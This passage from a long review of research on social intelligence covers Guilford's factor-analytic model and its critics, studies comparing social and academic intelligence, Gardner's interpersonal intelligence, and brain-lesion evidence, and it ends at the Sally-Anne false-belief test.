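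For the four invented tests, a researcher who believes in two separate abilities might predict that each test loads 0.7 on its own factor and zero on the other. The rotation closest to this target is exactly the words and people solution, and the squared differences add up to 0.28. A researcher who believes in *g* might predict that every test loads 0.7 on one factor and zero on the second. The rotation closest to that target is exactly the general solution, and the squared differences add up to 0.36. Each researcher finds a pattern fairly close to the prediction, and neither learns much about whether the other is wrong.

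A silly theory still fits badly here. If the target pairs vocabulary with faces and analogies with films, the best rotation leaves squared differences of 1.40. But two factors at right angles leave only one angle to choose, while ten leave 45 and 20 leave 190. In a large battery with many factors, the computer has much more freedom to find loadings that roughly match a theory's predictions, so silly theories start to look better.

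### Horn and Knapp's random theories

In a 1973 article on what they called the subjective character of the evidence for Guilford's model, John Horn and J. R. Knapp made up theories at random and put them through the same kind of analysis Guilford had used. The random theories got support comparable to what Guilford had offered for his own. His method gave hypotheses very little opportunity to fail, so a success was weak evidence for the theory.

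Guilford defended his rotations the following year, and Horn and Knapp replied in a note titled "Thirty wrongs do not make a right". The title points to a weakness in the project's record. The group had carried out about 40 analyses between 1949 and 1969, but if the method nearly always produces the expected factors, the fortieth success adds little to the first. Guilford's old trial with the trainees was a fairer test because it worked only while they didn't know the right answer, whereas a Procrustes rotation starts from the expected answer.

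None of this ruled out the abilities, but researchers had to test them another way. Horn and Knapp suggested that analysts report both how many of the predicted loadings appeared and how many substantial loadings appeared where the theory predicted none. A loose theory can do well on the first measure, but usually not on both.

### What the reanalyses found

Later researchers had a better tool, confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst states in advance which loadings are zero, then checks how well the whole model reproduces the correlations. The analyst cannot freely rotate the factors afterwards, and can compare several theories on the same data.

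Kelderman, Mellenbergh and Elshout (1981), in *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence*, compared models in this way on seven of Guilford's data sets. Guilford had always analysed his data with uncorrelated factors, but models of that kind did not fit. When the researchers let the factors correlate, Guilford's classification fitted better than the alternative they tried. This partly supported him, and by 1981 he had himself stopped insisting on uncorrelated factors. But allowing correlations was a large concession, because a broader ability could then explain why the narrow ones correlate, and *g* could return at the top.

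Other results were mixed. In one of the reanalyses that Butler reviews, Khattab examined 46 tests in 1982 and found the five operations hard to tell apart, particularly cognition and convergent production. This is a serious problem for Guilford's model, which gets its 120 abilities by multiplication, so merging two operations would leave 96. But in a 1987 reanalysis of 35 tests, all 11 of the correlated narrow factors examined were distinguishable. Butler's own analyses of three data sets supported both Guilford's model with correlated factors and models with broader factors above the narrow ones. Those data covered symbolic and semantic content, so they do not directly test the behavioral abilities.

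Critics also objected to Guilford's samples. Many of his factors came from restricted samples of military personnel. People who have passed a selection test differ less in general ability, which lowers the correlations between tests and makes abilities look more separate than they are. This objection has less force against the behavioral study, which used high school students.

### The overlap with IQ

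Tests can measure a real social factor that is still closely related to general intelligence. O'Sullivan and Guilford reported in 1966 that their tests had no substantial correlations with general intellectual abilities, a result not obtained with the George Washington test. Weis and Süß report that Probst gave the published six-test battery in 1982 and also found support for an independent ability. But no common social factor emerged when the analysis combined different types of assessment.

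Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton reached the opposite conclusion in 1991. They used the later four-test battery, the vocabulary subtest of Wechsler's adult intelligence scale, and a questionnaire on which people rated their own social skills. The social tests loaded on the same factor as vocabulary, and their correlations with the self-ratings were close to zero. The social tests consisted largely of pictures, which were meant to prevent this overlap with verbal ability.

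Weis and Süß count this as a failure of both discriminant and convergent validity. The overlap with vocabulary is the more serious problem, since the convergent failure may only mean that people are poor judges of their own social skill. A shared factor doesn't make the tests identical, and the original article is titled "Conceptually distinct but overlapping constructs", but when a social test groups with vocabulary, the analysis hasn't established that it measures something else.

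Two validation studies had already led Hoepfner to conclude that people with high verbal intelligence could do well on the tests without needing any behavioral intelligence, while some people with lower intelligence got very high behavioral scores. If he was right, clever people could reason out which cartoon panel came next, and others could see it from the characters' faces. The correlation with IQ would then depend on how many people in the sample used each method, which may help explain the disagreement.

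He also mentions correlations of about 0.50 between the tests and grades in various junior college courses. IQ tests predict grades roughly as well, and it is odd for a measure of social understanding to predict them so strongly. Unless the tests improved on the predictions of an IQ test, the correlations are better evidence of overlap with general intelligence than of a new ability.

In 1999 Romney and Pyryt revisited the behavioral cognition tests and found one factor where Guilford's group had found six. This finding counts against the Structure of Intellect but supports Thorndike fairly well, because the tests agreed with one another, which the early social intelligence tests had not done. It does not settle whether that one factor differs from *g*.

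John Carroll had also reduced the behavioral factors in his 1993 survey of the twentieth-century data sets, keeping a narrow ability called knowledge of behavioral content, roughly a familiarity with what faces, gestures and social exchanges mean. He classed it with the abilities that reflect knowledge and achievement. This treats it as something people learn through experience, much as they learn vocabulary, which would also be a reason for the two to correlate.

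## Tests, behaviour and self-reports compared, 1978–2007

While some psychologists argued over Guilford's rotations, others tried a simpler design, giving the same people a few social tests and a few tests of academic intelligence, this literature's term for the ability that IQ tests measure. In 1978 Daniel Keating used three of each, and all his social tests were written. One was the Chapin Social Insight Test, in which people read about a social problem and choose the most sensible explanation or solution. According to Weis and Süß, the social tests correlated no more strongly with one another than with the academic tests, and factor analysis showed no coherent pattern.

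In Keating's study, the social tests also predicted social functioning no better than the academic tests did. Accounts differ on how Keating measured social functioning. Weis and Süß describe reports by peers, while Kang and colleagues describe a Social Maturity Index derived from a personality questionnaire. If Keating used the questionnaire, the result is little evidence of how anyone behaved.

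Keating concluded that social intelligence "lacks empirical coherency", but he limited this conclusion to the measures he had used. Lievens and Chan (2017) give the remark in full in *Practical Intelligence, Emotional Intelligence, and Social Intelligence*, while Kang and colleagues quote it without the qualification. The omission matters because the next studies used different measures and got different results.

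### Photographs and interviews

Robert Sternberg and his colleagues asked people to judge relationships in photographs. Test-takers had to say whether a man and a woman were a real couple or strangers, or which of two people supervised the other. The researchers knew the correct answers, whereas Wedeck and Guilford had needed someone to decide what a face expressed. In 1989 Barnes and Sternberg found that scores correlated with people's own reports of their social competence but had no significant correlation with academic intelligence. A 1985 study by Sternberg and Smith had given a less clear result.

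In 1983 Ford and Tisak came closer to Thorndike's original idea by interviewing people and having judges rate their behaviour. The judges looked for effective speech, suitable answers and appropriate nonverbal behaviour. The researchers also collected ratings from the participants and people who knew them. This time the social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with the academic tests, and they formed their own factor. They also accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in how effectively people behaved in the interview, against 13 per cent for the academic tests. The advantage was slight, since these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.42 and 0.36. They also don't show how much the social measures improved prediction beyond the academic tests.

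Kang and colleagues have a more basic objection. Ford and Tisak measured academic intelligence with tests that had right and wrong answers and social intelligence largely with reports and ratings, so the two factors could as easily reflect two methods as two kinds of intelligence. The inclusion of effective speech in the judges' ratings counts a little against this, because it should have pulled the interview scores towards verbal ability.

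A year later Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward asked participants to play a doctor interviewing a patient. According to Weis (2008), in *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct*, raters scored participants on greeting patients and putting them at ease, asking about their main problems and their emotional ones, explaining decisions, inviting questions, and expressing understanding. Few of the correlations with academic intelligence and problem-solving were substantial, and some were negative. The scores were clearly separate from academic intelligence, but perhaps too separate, since Weis and Süß doubt that something that falls as academic intelligence rises should count as an intelligence. The scores may have measured bedside manner, which an intelligent but impatient person can lack.

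Lawrence Stricker's video test measured both behaviour and written judgment. Test-takers watched scenes in which a subordinate talked to a superior. In one part they replied aloud as the superior, and judges rated how effective and original the replies were. In the other part they wrote down what was going on, and raters scored their accuracy. In *Interpersonal Competence, Social Intelligence, and General Ability* (1983), Stricker gave the test to college students, including fraternity and sorority members, along with many other measures. A factor analysis produced five factors: general ability, age, sex, halo, and how far the student sat from the television. The written judgments loaded clearly on general ability. The spoken replies did not load on any factor, and Stricker admitted that he could not determine what they measured.

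Lawrence Stricker and Donald Rock did little better with the test in 1990. The social measures correlated with one another at between −0.08 and 0.37, and the written judgments correlated at 0.30 with a verbal intelligence test. The written answers about the scenes therefore seemed to reflect general ability, while it was unclear what the spoken answers to the same scenes measured. A score that correlates with nothing will also have a low correlation with IQ, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that a test measures a separate ability.

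### Asking people about themselves

Questionnaires separated social intelligence from general intelligence most clearly. In 1986 Marlowe set out to show that social intelligence was independent of academic intelligence. He asked people about their social interest, confidence in social situations, empathy and social skills, and their answers had almost no correlation with their scores on tests of academic ability. The answers formed five factors rather than the four he had expected, and one of them was social anxiety, which is hard to see as a form of intelligence.

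We should expect a near-zero correlation between IQ tests and self-report questionnaires whether or not a social ability exists, because an IQ test records whether people get answers right and a questionnaire records what they believe about themselves, or would like others to believe. In 1990, Brown and Anthony collected self-ratings and peer ratings of both social behaviour and personality, along with a test of general ability. One of the three factors they found was academic intelligence, another contained all the peer ratings, and the third contained all the self-ratings, so the ratings grouped by who made them rather than by whether they described social behaviour or personality.

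The same difficulty affects comparisons among the social measures. Morrison (2005), in *Investigating the Integrative Nature of the Social Competence Inventory*, gave 247 people seven self-report questionnaires on social competence and one emotional intelligence test with scored answers. The questionnaires fitted under four factors and the scored test formed a fifth. Morrison took this as a sign that social competence and emotional intelligence are distinct, but the scored test was also the only measure that wasn't a questionnaire, so the difference in format could also explain the result. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Morrison notes that researchers often write "skill" when they have measured only people's view of their own skill.

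### What people can do and what they usually do

Lee Cronbach, who had criticized the empathy scores, also drew the distinction needed to interpret the questionnaires. Maximal performance is what a person can do when tested and trying, and typical performance is what the person usually does. Klehe and Latham (2013), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, trace the distinction's use for tests to Cronbach's 1960 work and its use for job performance to a 1988 paper by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli.

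Sackett and his colleagues used checkout scanners to measure how fast supermarket cashiers worked over ordinary shifts. They then asked the cashiers to ring up a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers on the test were often not the fastest on a normal day. The researchers argued that a measure captures maximum performance when people know someone is evaluating them, accept the instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly.

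If people's usual and best performance differ when they scan groceries, they should also differ when they deal with people. Someone may know how to calm an angry colleague but seldom do it. Lievens and Chan treat self-reports and peer reports as measures of typical performance, and scored tests as measures of maximal performance. On that reading, Marlowe's questionnaires and an IQ test differ in both subject matter and the kind of performance they measure.

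In studies published in 2005 and 2007, the Austrian psychologists Freudenthaler and Neubauer isolated the effect of a test's instructions. They described emotional situations and offered several possible responses to each. When they asked which response was best, the scores were related mainly to intelligence. When they asked people what they usually do, the scores were related mainly to personality. The situations and the multiple-choice format stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. This is a strong reason to distrust any claim, based on questions about habits, that emotional intelligence is separate from IQ.

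People in Ford and Tisak's rated interview knew that others were watching and had to behave well for only a short time, much as in the cashiers' test. So the difference between typical and maximal performance does not explain why interview behaviour separated from IQ, though the halo effect still might.

### Several methods in one study

From 1995, a group around the psychologist Jeanne Day at Notre Dame used Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers measure each trait in several ways. Confirmatory factor analysis let them separate the trait's effect on each score from the method's. The correlations between the trait factors are free of most measurement error, so they can be compared with Spearman's corrected correlations.

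Wong, Day, Maxwell and Meara measured academic intelligence, social perception, and effectiveness in a first conversation between a man and a woman, which they videotaped and rated. For social perception they used two old tests, the George Washington subtest on the mental states behind words and Guilford's Expression Grouping. The three traits came out as separate factors, but social perception correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67, or 45 per cent of variance shared) than with effectiveness in the conversation (0.54, or 29 per cent).

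In a second study the group split the cognitive side into social perception, social insight and social knowledge. In one knowledge test, people had to spot breaches of etiquette in drawings. Insight and knowledge were each separable from academic intelligence, though positively related to it. The group could not separate perception from insight.

Jones and Day then borrowed a distinction from research on general intelligence between fluid ability, used to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability, which is what people have learned. Their measure of fluid social ability was social cognitive flexibility. People watched short clips of ambiguous social situations, or read descriptions of them, and listed every interpretation they could think of. Flexibility was separable from academic problem-solving, but social knowledge was not. The result is hard to interpret because the flexibility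 tasks rewarded the number of ideas, while the academic tasks rewarded correct answers. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2002 by adding a measure of general creativity, which was related to the social factors but distinct from them.

Researchers also gave the same tests different labels. Wong's group used Expression Grouping to test social perception, while Jones and Day used it to test social knowledge. The same happened to Social Translations, Guilford's verbal test. Treating one thing as two because it has two names is known as the jangle fallacy, and it makes the findings hard to combine. When "social knowledge" separates from academic ability in one study and merges with it in the next, the two studies may have measured different things.

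Kang and colleagues, including Day and Meara, counted the model tests in Wong's and Jones's papers. Models that merged one social ability with one academic ability fitted the data in only one of four tests, and no single-factor model fitted. Kang's group considers this some of the strongest evidence that social and academic intelligence are distinct. The correlations they report, which also cover the 2000 study by Lee's group, support the distinction less well. Social abilities correlated with one another at 0.30 to 0.63 and with academic abilities at 0.13 to 0.79, and the highest correlation in the set was between a social ability and an academic one.

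In 2000, Lee, Wong, Day, Maxwell and Thorpe looked for a general social intelligence above the narrower ones. They found four distinct abilities (fluid social, crystallized social, fluid academic and crystallized academic) and grouped the social pair under one broader factor and the academic pair under another. The two broad factors correlated at 0.37. A simpler model in which they did not correlate fitted about as well, and the simpler model is normally preferred in such cases. Kang and colleagues accept that, by some standards, the social factor may therefore not be an intelligence. But the 0.37 correlation was statistically significant, so the data do not settle the matter.

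Weis and Süß accept that these studies show several social abilities, but object that the models mixed tests with self-reports and ratings. Tests and reports meant to measure the same trait loaded on it very differently, even when the models included method factors.

### Tests only

Weis and Süß's own model leaves out self-reports. It contains social understanding, social memory, social perception (speed in picking out social cues), social creativity and social knowledge. It excludes behaviour because moods, aims, personality and the situation also affect it. Weis and Süß first tested understanding, memory and knowledge in 118 school pupils and first-year psychology students, using written, pictorial and video material. The three factors correlated at 0.42 to 0.50 once a further factor accounted for what the written tests had in common. *Reviving the search for social intelligence* (2007)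 reports low correlations with academic intelligence, except for social memory.

Of the three factors, social knowledge has less support than it appears to. The researchers measured it with a single test, an inventory of practical know-how for business managers, which they divided into three parts, and parts of one test nearly always agree. The students' average age was under 20, so they presumably had little management experience.

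Weis then built a new battery, the Social Intelligence Test Magdeburg, from recordings of real people's lives. For the understanding tasks, test-takers followed eight people through letters, sound recordings, photographs and videos, and judged what each was feeling and thinking and how they got on with others. The correct answers came from the eight people themselves, some of whom were Weis's friends and relatives. She compared the results with a broad German intelligence test in two samples.

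| Correlation between factors | 126 university students | Adults aged 23 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding and reasoning | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Social memory and ordinary memory | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social understanding and social memory | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Among the adults, memory for social details was much more closely related to ordinary memory than to understanding people, and Weis found no general social factor in this group. Her data support Wechsler fairly well on memory but contradict him on understanding. Unreliable tests don't explain the contradiction, since the understanding tasks had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.85 in the adult sample.

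It is less clear what the understanding scores do measure. Each score depends on the distance between a test-taker's rating and the real person's answer, which is close to the scores Cronbach criticised, and using the scale cautiously could raise the score. Consistent habits in using the scale would also make the scores reliable. The battery showed no convergent validity with an existing test of sensitivity to nonverbal cues.

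### A real ability or a method effect

Method variance explains the questionnaire results almost completely. It should separate self-reports on any subject from IQ tests, and self-reports of a social skill from scored tests of the same skill. Both happened. Weis and Süß found no agreement between their tests and self-reported social skill, and the self-reports mostly measured personality.

Method effects are a poorer explanation for the results of studies that measured both social and academic intelligence with several kinds of material. Weis removed from her social task scores everything the intelligence test could predict and still found the same two social factors. Method effects can also make the two kinds of intelligence look less distinct. The social perception factor that correlated at 0.67 with academic intelligence was based partly on a written, vocabulary-like task from the 1920s,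 and a better test might have overlapped less.

The weakest point in the case for a real ability is that different measures of it seldom agreed, except among questionnaires. If people had a general skill with others, the measures should agree at least moderately. Several narrower skills, each somewhat independent of IQ, would fit the evidence better than the single social intelligence most of these researchers were looking for.

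Few researchers have measured actual behaviour, though it might have settled the matter. Weis explains that every type of situation needs its own rating scheme, raters need careful training, and people cannot be tested in groups. The nearest large body of evidence comes from assessment centres, where employers watch candidates in role-plays, group discussions and similar exercises. Lievens and Chan report that ratings of the same competency agree poorly from one exercise to the next, while ratings of different competencies within one exercise agree closely. Researchers used to blame the ratings, but the more recent view is that people really do behave better in some situations than in others. If so, a rating from one interview is a poor guide to how the same person would handle a quarrel or a party.

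## Gardner's interpersonal intelligence, from 1983

Howard Gardner, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, made hardly any use of tests in arguing for a separate ability to understand people. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skilled use of the body), interpersonal and intrapersonal. He later added an eighth, naturalist intelligence, the ability to tell apart plants, animals and other natural things. Interpersonal intelligence is the ability to understand other people and work with them, so it is roughly what Thorndike called social intelligence. Intrapersonal intelligence is knowledge of one's own feelings and wants.

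Thorndike had left open whether people who are good with ideas are also good with people, but Gardner's *In a Nutshell* (2006), a short restatement of his theory, states that a high level of one intelligence does not require a high level of another. Gardner has variously called the intelligences independent "to a significant extent", "relatively independent" and "semi-independent". A correlation of 0.4 between two of them would refute full independence but could be consistent with relative independence.

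### Eight criteria, weighed by judgment

Gardner first asked whether a skill lets people solve problems that matter in some culture. He excluded the ability to recognise faces at this stage, although part of a subtest in the George Washington test had covered it. He then judged the remaining candidates against eight criteria and accepted those that met "all or a healthy majority" of them. *Frames of Mind* discusses interpersonal intelligence at length, but the evidence in the table comes from the 2006 summary.

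| Criterion | Gardner's evidence for interpersonal intelligence | How well it separates the skill from general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Brain damage can isolate the ability | Frontal-lobe injuries can change social conduct and spare other problem-solving | Well, if the other abilities really are intact |
| Some people are exceptional at it | Anne Sullivan, who taught the deaf and blind Helen Keller with little formal training | Poorly, because her success doesn't show that her other abilities were ordinary |
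| It has an identifiable core operation | Noticing differences in people's moods, temperaments, motivations and intentions | Poorly, because this only defines the skill |
| It has its own path of development, up to an expert level | Infants' attachment to their mothers, and the adult skill of leaders, therapists and salespeople | Poorly, because general reasoning develops over the same years |
| It has a plausible evolutionary history | Long childhoods, and group hunting that required cooperation | Poorly, because group hunting also takes planning and language |
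| Experimental psychology supports it | None | – |
| Correlations among tests support it | None | – |
| A symbol system can encode it | None, though he infers from Sullivan's story that the skill doesn't depend on language | – |

Gardner concluded that interpersonal intelligence qualifies as an intelligence. It met five of his eight criteria, but he never said how many were needed or how much each should count. His handling of "existential intelligence", the ability to think about life's largest questions, shows how much depended on his judgment. He thought it did reasonably well on the criteria, but held it back because he had seen too little evidence that parts of the brain specialise in such questions. A lack of brain evidence was therefore enough to keep out existential intelligence, although a lack of support from test correlations did not keep out interpersonal intelligence. In the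 interview *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, Gardner said that he had never revisited the eight criteria and that other people could use them "so long as they don't attribute their conclusions to me".

### Why Gardner set the tests aside

*Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, an article on the website of the IQ-test company RIOT IQ, quotes Gardner acknowledging that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others. His explanation in *In a Nutshell* is that nearly all IQ subtests reward quick answers to verbal or logical questions, so they measure the same two intelligences repeatedly. He thought the correlations might shrink substantially if psychologists used "intelligence-fair" assessment, which observes each ability in its natural setting. For interpersonal intelligence, an observer might watch how someone handles a conflict or persuades others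 to act. His criticism had some basis, since the written social tests of the 1920s did turn into reading tests. Other researchers could check his prediction about the correlations.

Gardner and his colleagues tried this kind of assessment in the 1980s in Project Spectrum, which set up activities for preschool children and recorded distinct profiles in children as young as three or four. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) explain that the project also led him to decide against becoming directly involved in making tests, because they took a great deal of time and money to develop and a school might use them to label a child "interpersonally stupid".

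Gardner has also changed what he would accept as evidence against the theory. In 1993 he and Joseph Walters wrote that significant correlations among the intelligences, on appropriate assessments, would invalidate their independence. In 2006 Gardner and Moran argued that correlations could instead reflect the way the intelligences interact. By 2026 he said that no experiment could prove the theory right or wrong. He compared his method to geology and evolutionary biology, where researchers also piece together many kinds of observation. But geologists can predict how fast continents should be moving and then measure it, and Gardner offers no comparable prediction about interpersonal intelligence.

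Gardner still says he might combine two intelligences if convinced that they were highly correlated. This doesn't help with interpersonal intelligence, because he also says he would not take seriously any test that claims to measure it. He would rather rely on parents, teachers and coaches who know a child well, but their ratings are open to the halo effect.

### Visser's sixteen tests

For her thesis, *Beyond g*, Beth Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences, a separate test of general ability, and a personality inventory. Most of the intelligences had nonverbal measures. Visser published an article under the same title with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006.

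Scores on the tests correlated positively with one another, and a factor analysis produced a large general factor. The two tests with the highest loadings on it were a mathematical reasoning test and, more surprisingly, a classification task meant to measure naturalist intelligence. Most of the tests, including the interpersonal ones, also correlated with the separate measure of general ability. The exceptions were the musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests.

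That counts against full independence, but it doesn't establish a large overlap. In a sample of 200, a correlation of about 0.14 is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. A test can therefore correlate significantly with general ability while sharing as little as 2 per cent of its variance with it. The musical and bodily results also give Gardner some support.

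Gardner replied that the tests relied on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, summarises Visser, Ashton and Vernon's answer. They argued that two tests correlate when the same people do well on both, and that using language or reasoning in a task isn't enough to cause this. If everyone understands the instructions for a test of musical pitch, for example, language can't explain why some people score higher than others. They also asked Gardner to supply his own measures.

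Their answer works for tasks that everyone can follow, but less well for tests in which people read about social situations, where a large vocabulary may help. Gardner's objection also creates a problem for his own theory. He counts working out people's hidden intentions as part of interpersonal intelligence, and this takes inference, so a test with no logical demands would not measure the skill he described.

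### Waterhouse's critiques

Lynn Waterhouse of the College of New Jersey had already criticised the theory more broadly in *Multiple Intelligences, the Mozart Effect, and Emotional Intelligence* (2006). The paper cites reviews from 1994, 2000 and 2004 that found no studies validating the intelligences, and a concession by Gardner and a co-author in 2000 that there was "little hard evidence" for the theory. Her most serious objection is that Gardner declined to define testable components, without which nobody can say which results would confirm or refute interpersonal intelligence.

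Gardner and some of his supporters had pointed to schools that used the theory successfully. Waterhouse replied that teachers who use the theory in class are already assuming it is true, and that the method's novelty and teachers' enthusiasm could explain better results. She also cited the correlations among IQ subtests against the theory, but these are weak evidence about interpersonal intelligence because IQ tests contain almost nothing that resembles it.

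Gardner and Moran showed that Waterhouse was wrong to write that Gardner had merged the interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligences in 1999. On the larger question, they said that Gardner had built the theory from hundreds of empirical studies and that scientists make progress by synthesis as well as by experiment. Waterhouse answered in 2023 that a theorist can create a theory by reading other people's research but can't validate it that way. She is right, because Gardner used those studies to draw up his list, so they can't also serve as an independent check on it.

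Her 2023 paper also calls the theory a neuromyth, a popular but unscientific belief about the brain. Gardner had objected to that label in *A Misunderstanding of MI Theory* (2020). In the 2026 interview, without naming her, he dismissed as "nonsense" the charge that the theory lacks empirical support.

### Later studies with tasks

In one of two factor studies from 2010 that Waterhouse describes, Almeida and colleagues gave 294 children a conventional battery of aptitude tests and tasks for six of Gardner's intelligences, not including the interpersonal one. They found no general factor common to the two batteries. The conventional tests loaded on one factor and Gardner's tasks on another. This supports Gardner a little, since his tasks seem to have measured something that the aptitude tests missed, though their different format could also explain the split. But the six intelligences shared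 a single factor, which counts against his claim that they are independent.

Castejón, Pérez and Gilar analysed Project Spectrum activities, the kind of assessment that Gardner considers fair. No model fitted fully. The best one kept the intelligences partly distinct but allowed them to correlate, much as Guilford's classification had fitted better once its factors could correlate. The intelligences therefore still correlated on tasks of this kind, though the result doesn't show whether the correlations were smaller than those among IQ subtests. An earlier factor analysis gave Gardner more support, finding separate linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial scales.

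His scheme does much better on questionnaires. In *Project GIFT*, a programme in Hong Kong schools, students rated how well 24 statements described them. According to *Development and Evaluation of a Pioneer School-Based Gifted Education Program*, a model with eight factors, one for each intelligence, fitted their answers closely. But in *What Makes You Think You're so Smart?*, 200 people estimated their levels of the eight abilities and then took two tests of each. Most overestimated themselves in most areas, and their estimates generally correlated only modestly with their scores. The eight factors may therefore reflect how students describe themselves rather than how their abilities are organised.

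### Uneven profiles and g

Gardner is right that people's abilities are uneven, but psychologists who believe in *g* expect that too. If eight abilities each load 0.6 on *g* and have nothing else in common, and scores are normally distributed, about 86 per cent of people will be above average on at least one ability and below average on at least one other. If the abilities were completely independent, the figure would be 99 per cent. Finding a child who is good with people and poor at arithmetic is therefore hardly any evidence for one theory over the other.

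Education Next's *Reframing the Mind* makes the related complaint that Gardner misdescribes his opponents. Most specialists in mental testing accept a hierarchy of abilities like the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, not one undivided intelligence. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) calls this kind of hierarchy the most accepted modern theory.

If "relatively independent" means that the intelligences correlate moderately but remain distinguishable, Gardner's theory fits this hierarchy fairly well, and interpersonal intelligence could be one of the abilities below *g*. But he has written that his theory is incompatible with *g*, and the test results contradict that stronger claim. As recently as 2026 he said that strength in one of the linguistic, logical and spatial faculties does not predict strength in the other two, but psychologists have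 repeatedly found since Spearman's study of schoolboys that, on average, it does.

Gardner admits that the theory's reception depended on the word "intelligence." If he had written about multiple talents, he says, even his critics would have agreed with him and dropped the subject. He also thinks Daniel Goleman's popular work on emotional intelligence has since brought both personal intelligences into mental testing. But his own case that the intelligences are independent has always relied less on tests than on patients who lose one ability after a brain injury and keep the others.

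## Evidence from brain injury, autism and imaging, from 1985

Neurologists call this pattern a dissociation: an injury or disorder impairs one ability and leaves another intact. It seems a more direct way to separate social from general intelligence than comparing test scores, and Gardner made it one of his criteria. But a single dissociation is not conclusive. If a patient does badly on a test of reading people but normally on an IQ test, the two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or the social test may be harder, so that a mild general loss appears there first.

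In a double dissociation, one patient does normally on an IQ test but reads people badly, and another reads people normally but does badly on the IQ test. A difference in difficulty between the tests can't explain both cases, because one patient must have passed the harder test and failed the easier one.

Even a double dissociation doesn't show how strongly the two abilities correlate in healthy people. A broken right wrist weakens only the right hand, and a broken left wrist only the left. Yet people with a strong right grip usually have a strong left grip too, because build, health and exercise affect both hands. Two mental abilities could likewise depend on separate brain tissue and still correlate highly, if the same genes and upbringing shaped both. Studies of patients can therefore show that a person can lose social skill and keep general intelligence, but not that a social test will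 add anything to an IQ test in a school or an office.

### Patients who kept their IQ

In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. Surgeons had removed a large tumour from above his eye sockets, and he was left with damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. Before the operation he was happily married, with two children, and a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* Afterwards his intellect and memory were above average. But *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours.

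An IQ test would have missed EVR's problem. But his difficulty choosing a restaurant suggests that he may have lost something broader than social skill, such as the ability to weigh options and settle on one, which marriages and business partnerships also require. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him problems about social situations, and he thought of responses and foresaw their consequences as well as healthy people did. He would probably have passed most of the social intelligence tests that psychologists had written since the 1920s. His case separates social conduct from IQ and also from social understanding, much as typical performance can differ from maximal performance.

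Bar-On, Tranel and colleagues (2003), in *Exploring the neurological substrate of emotional and social intelligence*, compared two groups of 12 patients. One group had damage to the areas that Damasio thought use bodily feelings to guide choices, including the part of the frontal lobes that EVR had lost. The other had damage elsewhere. The first group scored lower on emotional intelligence despite having normal IQs, and the researchers concluded that emotional and social intelligence depend on a brain system independent of the one for cognitive intelligence. However, they measured emotional intelligence with Reuven Bar-On's questionnaire, on which people rate themselves. Scores on such questionnaires correlate only weakly with IQ in almost any sample and overlap notably with measures of personality, so the injuries may have lowered the scores by changing the patients' temperaments or their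 opinions of themselves.

### Mapping the wounds of Vietnam veterans

In 2014, Aron Barbey and colleagues avoided the questionnaire problem by using the MSCEIT, the leading emotional intelligence test with scored answers. They gave it to 152 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War, along with a Wechsler IQ test and a personality inventory. The damage was fairly confined because slow-moving metal fragments had caused most of the wounds.

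The researchers divided the brain into tiny cubes. For each cube, they compared the scores of men who had damage there with those of men who didn't, then corrected for the large number of comparisons. The veterans' general intelligence and personality scores predicted their emotional intelligence scores, and all three depended on a shared network of frontal, temporal and parietal areas. In a follow-up, *Lesion Mapping the Four-Factor Structure of Emotional Intelligence* (Operskalski, Paul and colleagues, 2015), some of the same researchers statistically removed that overlap and found that low emotional intelligence was still associated with damage to the left parietal cortex and to the right orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye socket.

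The veterans' results support partial separation, with considerable overlap. The overlap may look larger in this sample than it would elsewhere, because a large wound tends to lower every score at once, which makes unrelated abilities correlate. The sample is also narrow. Martín-Aguiar, Fernández-Berrocal and Megías-Robles (2026), in *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence*, found only four lesion studies that met their criteria, and three of them used men from the same veterans' registry.

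One of those three did find something close to a double dissociation, but between parts of emotional intelligence. Men with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes did worse at understanding and managing emotions, and men with damage higher up on the sides did worse at perceiving and using them. This is evidence against a single emotional ability, but it doesn't show how either pair of abilities relates to *g*.

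Barbey's group also found that brain areas important for social functioning are vital to general and emotional intelligence. The University of Illinois' *Team studies the social origins of intelligence in the brain* presents this as evidence that general intelligence emerges from social and emotional life. The overlap fits equally well with Wechsler's opposite view, that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to people. It could also mean that one fragment had hit two separate but neighbouring systems.

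### False beliefs in autism and Williams syndrome

Also in 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known evidence that children can have specific difficulty understanding other minds. They tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A child watched a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, then moved the marble to a box. When Sally came back, the experimenter asked the child where she would look for it. To answer correctly, the child had to choose the basket, where Sally believed the marble was, rather than the box, where it actually was. Most children can do this from about the age of four.

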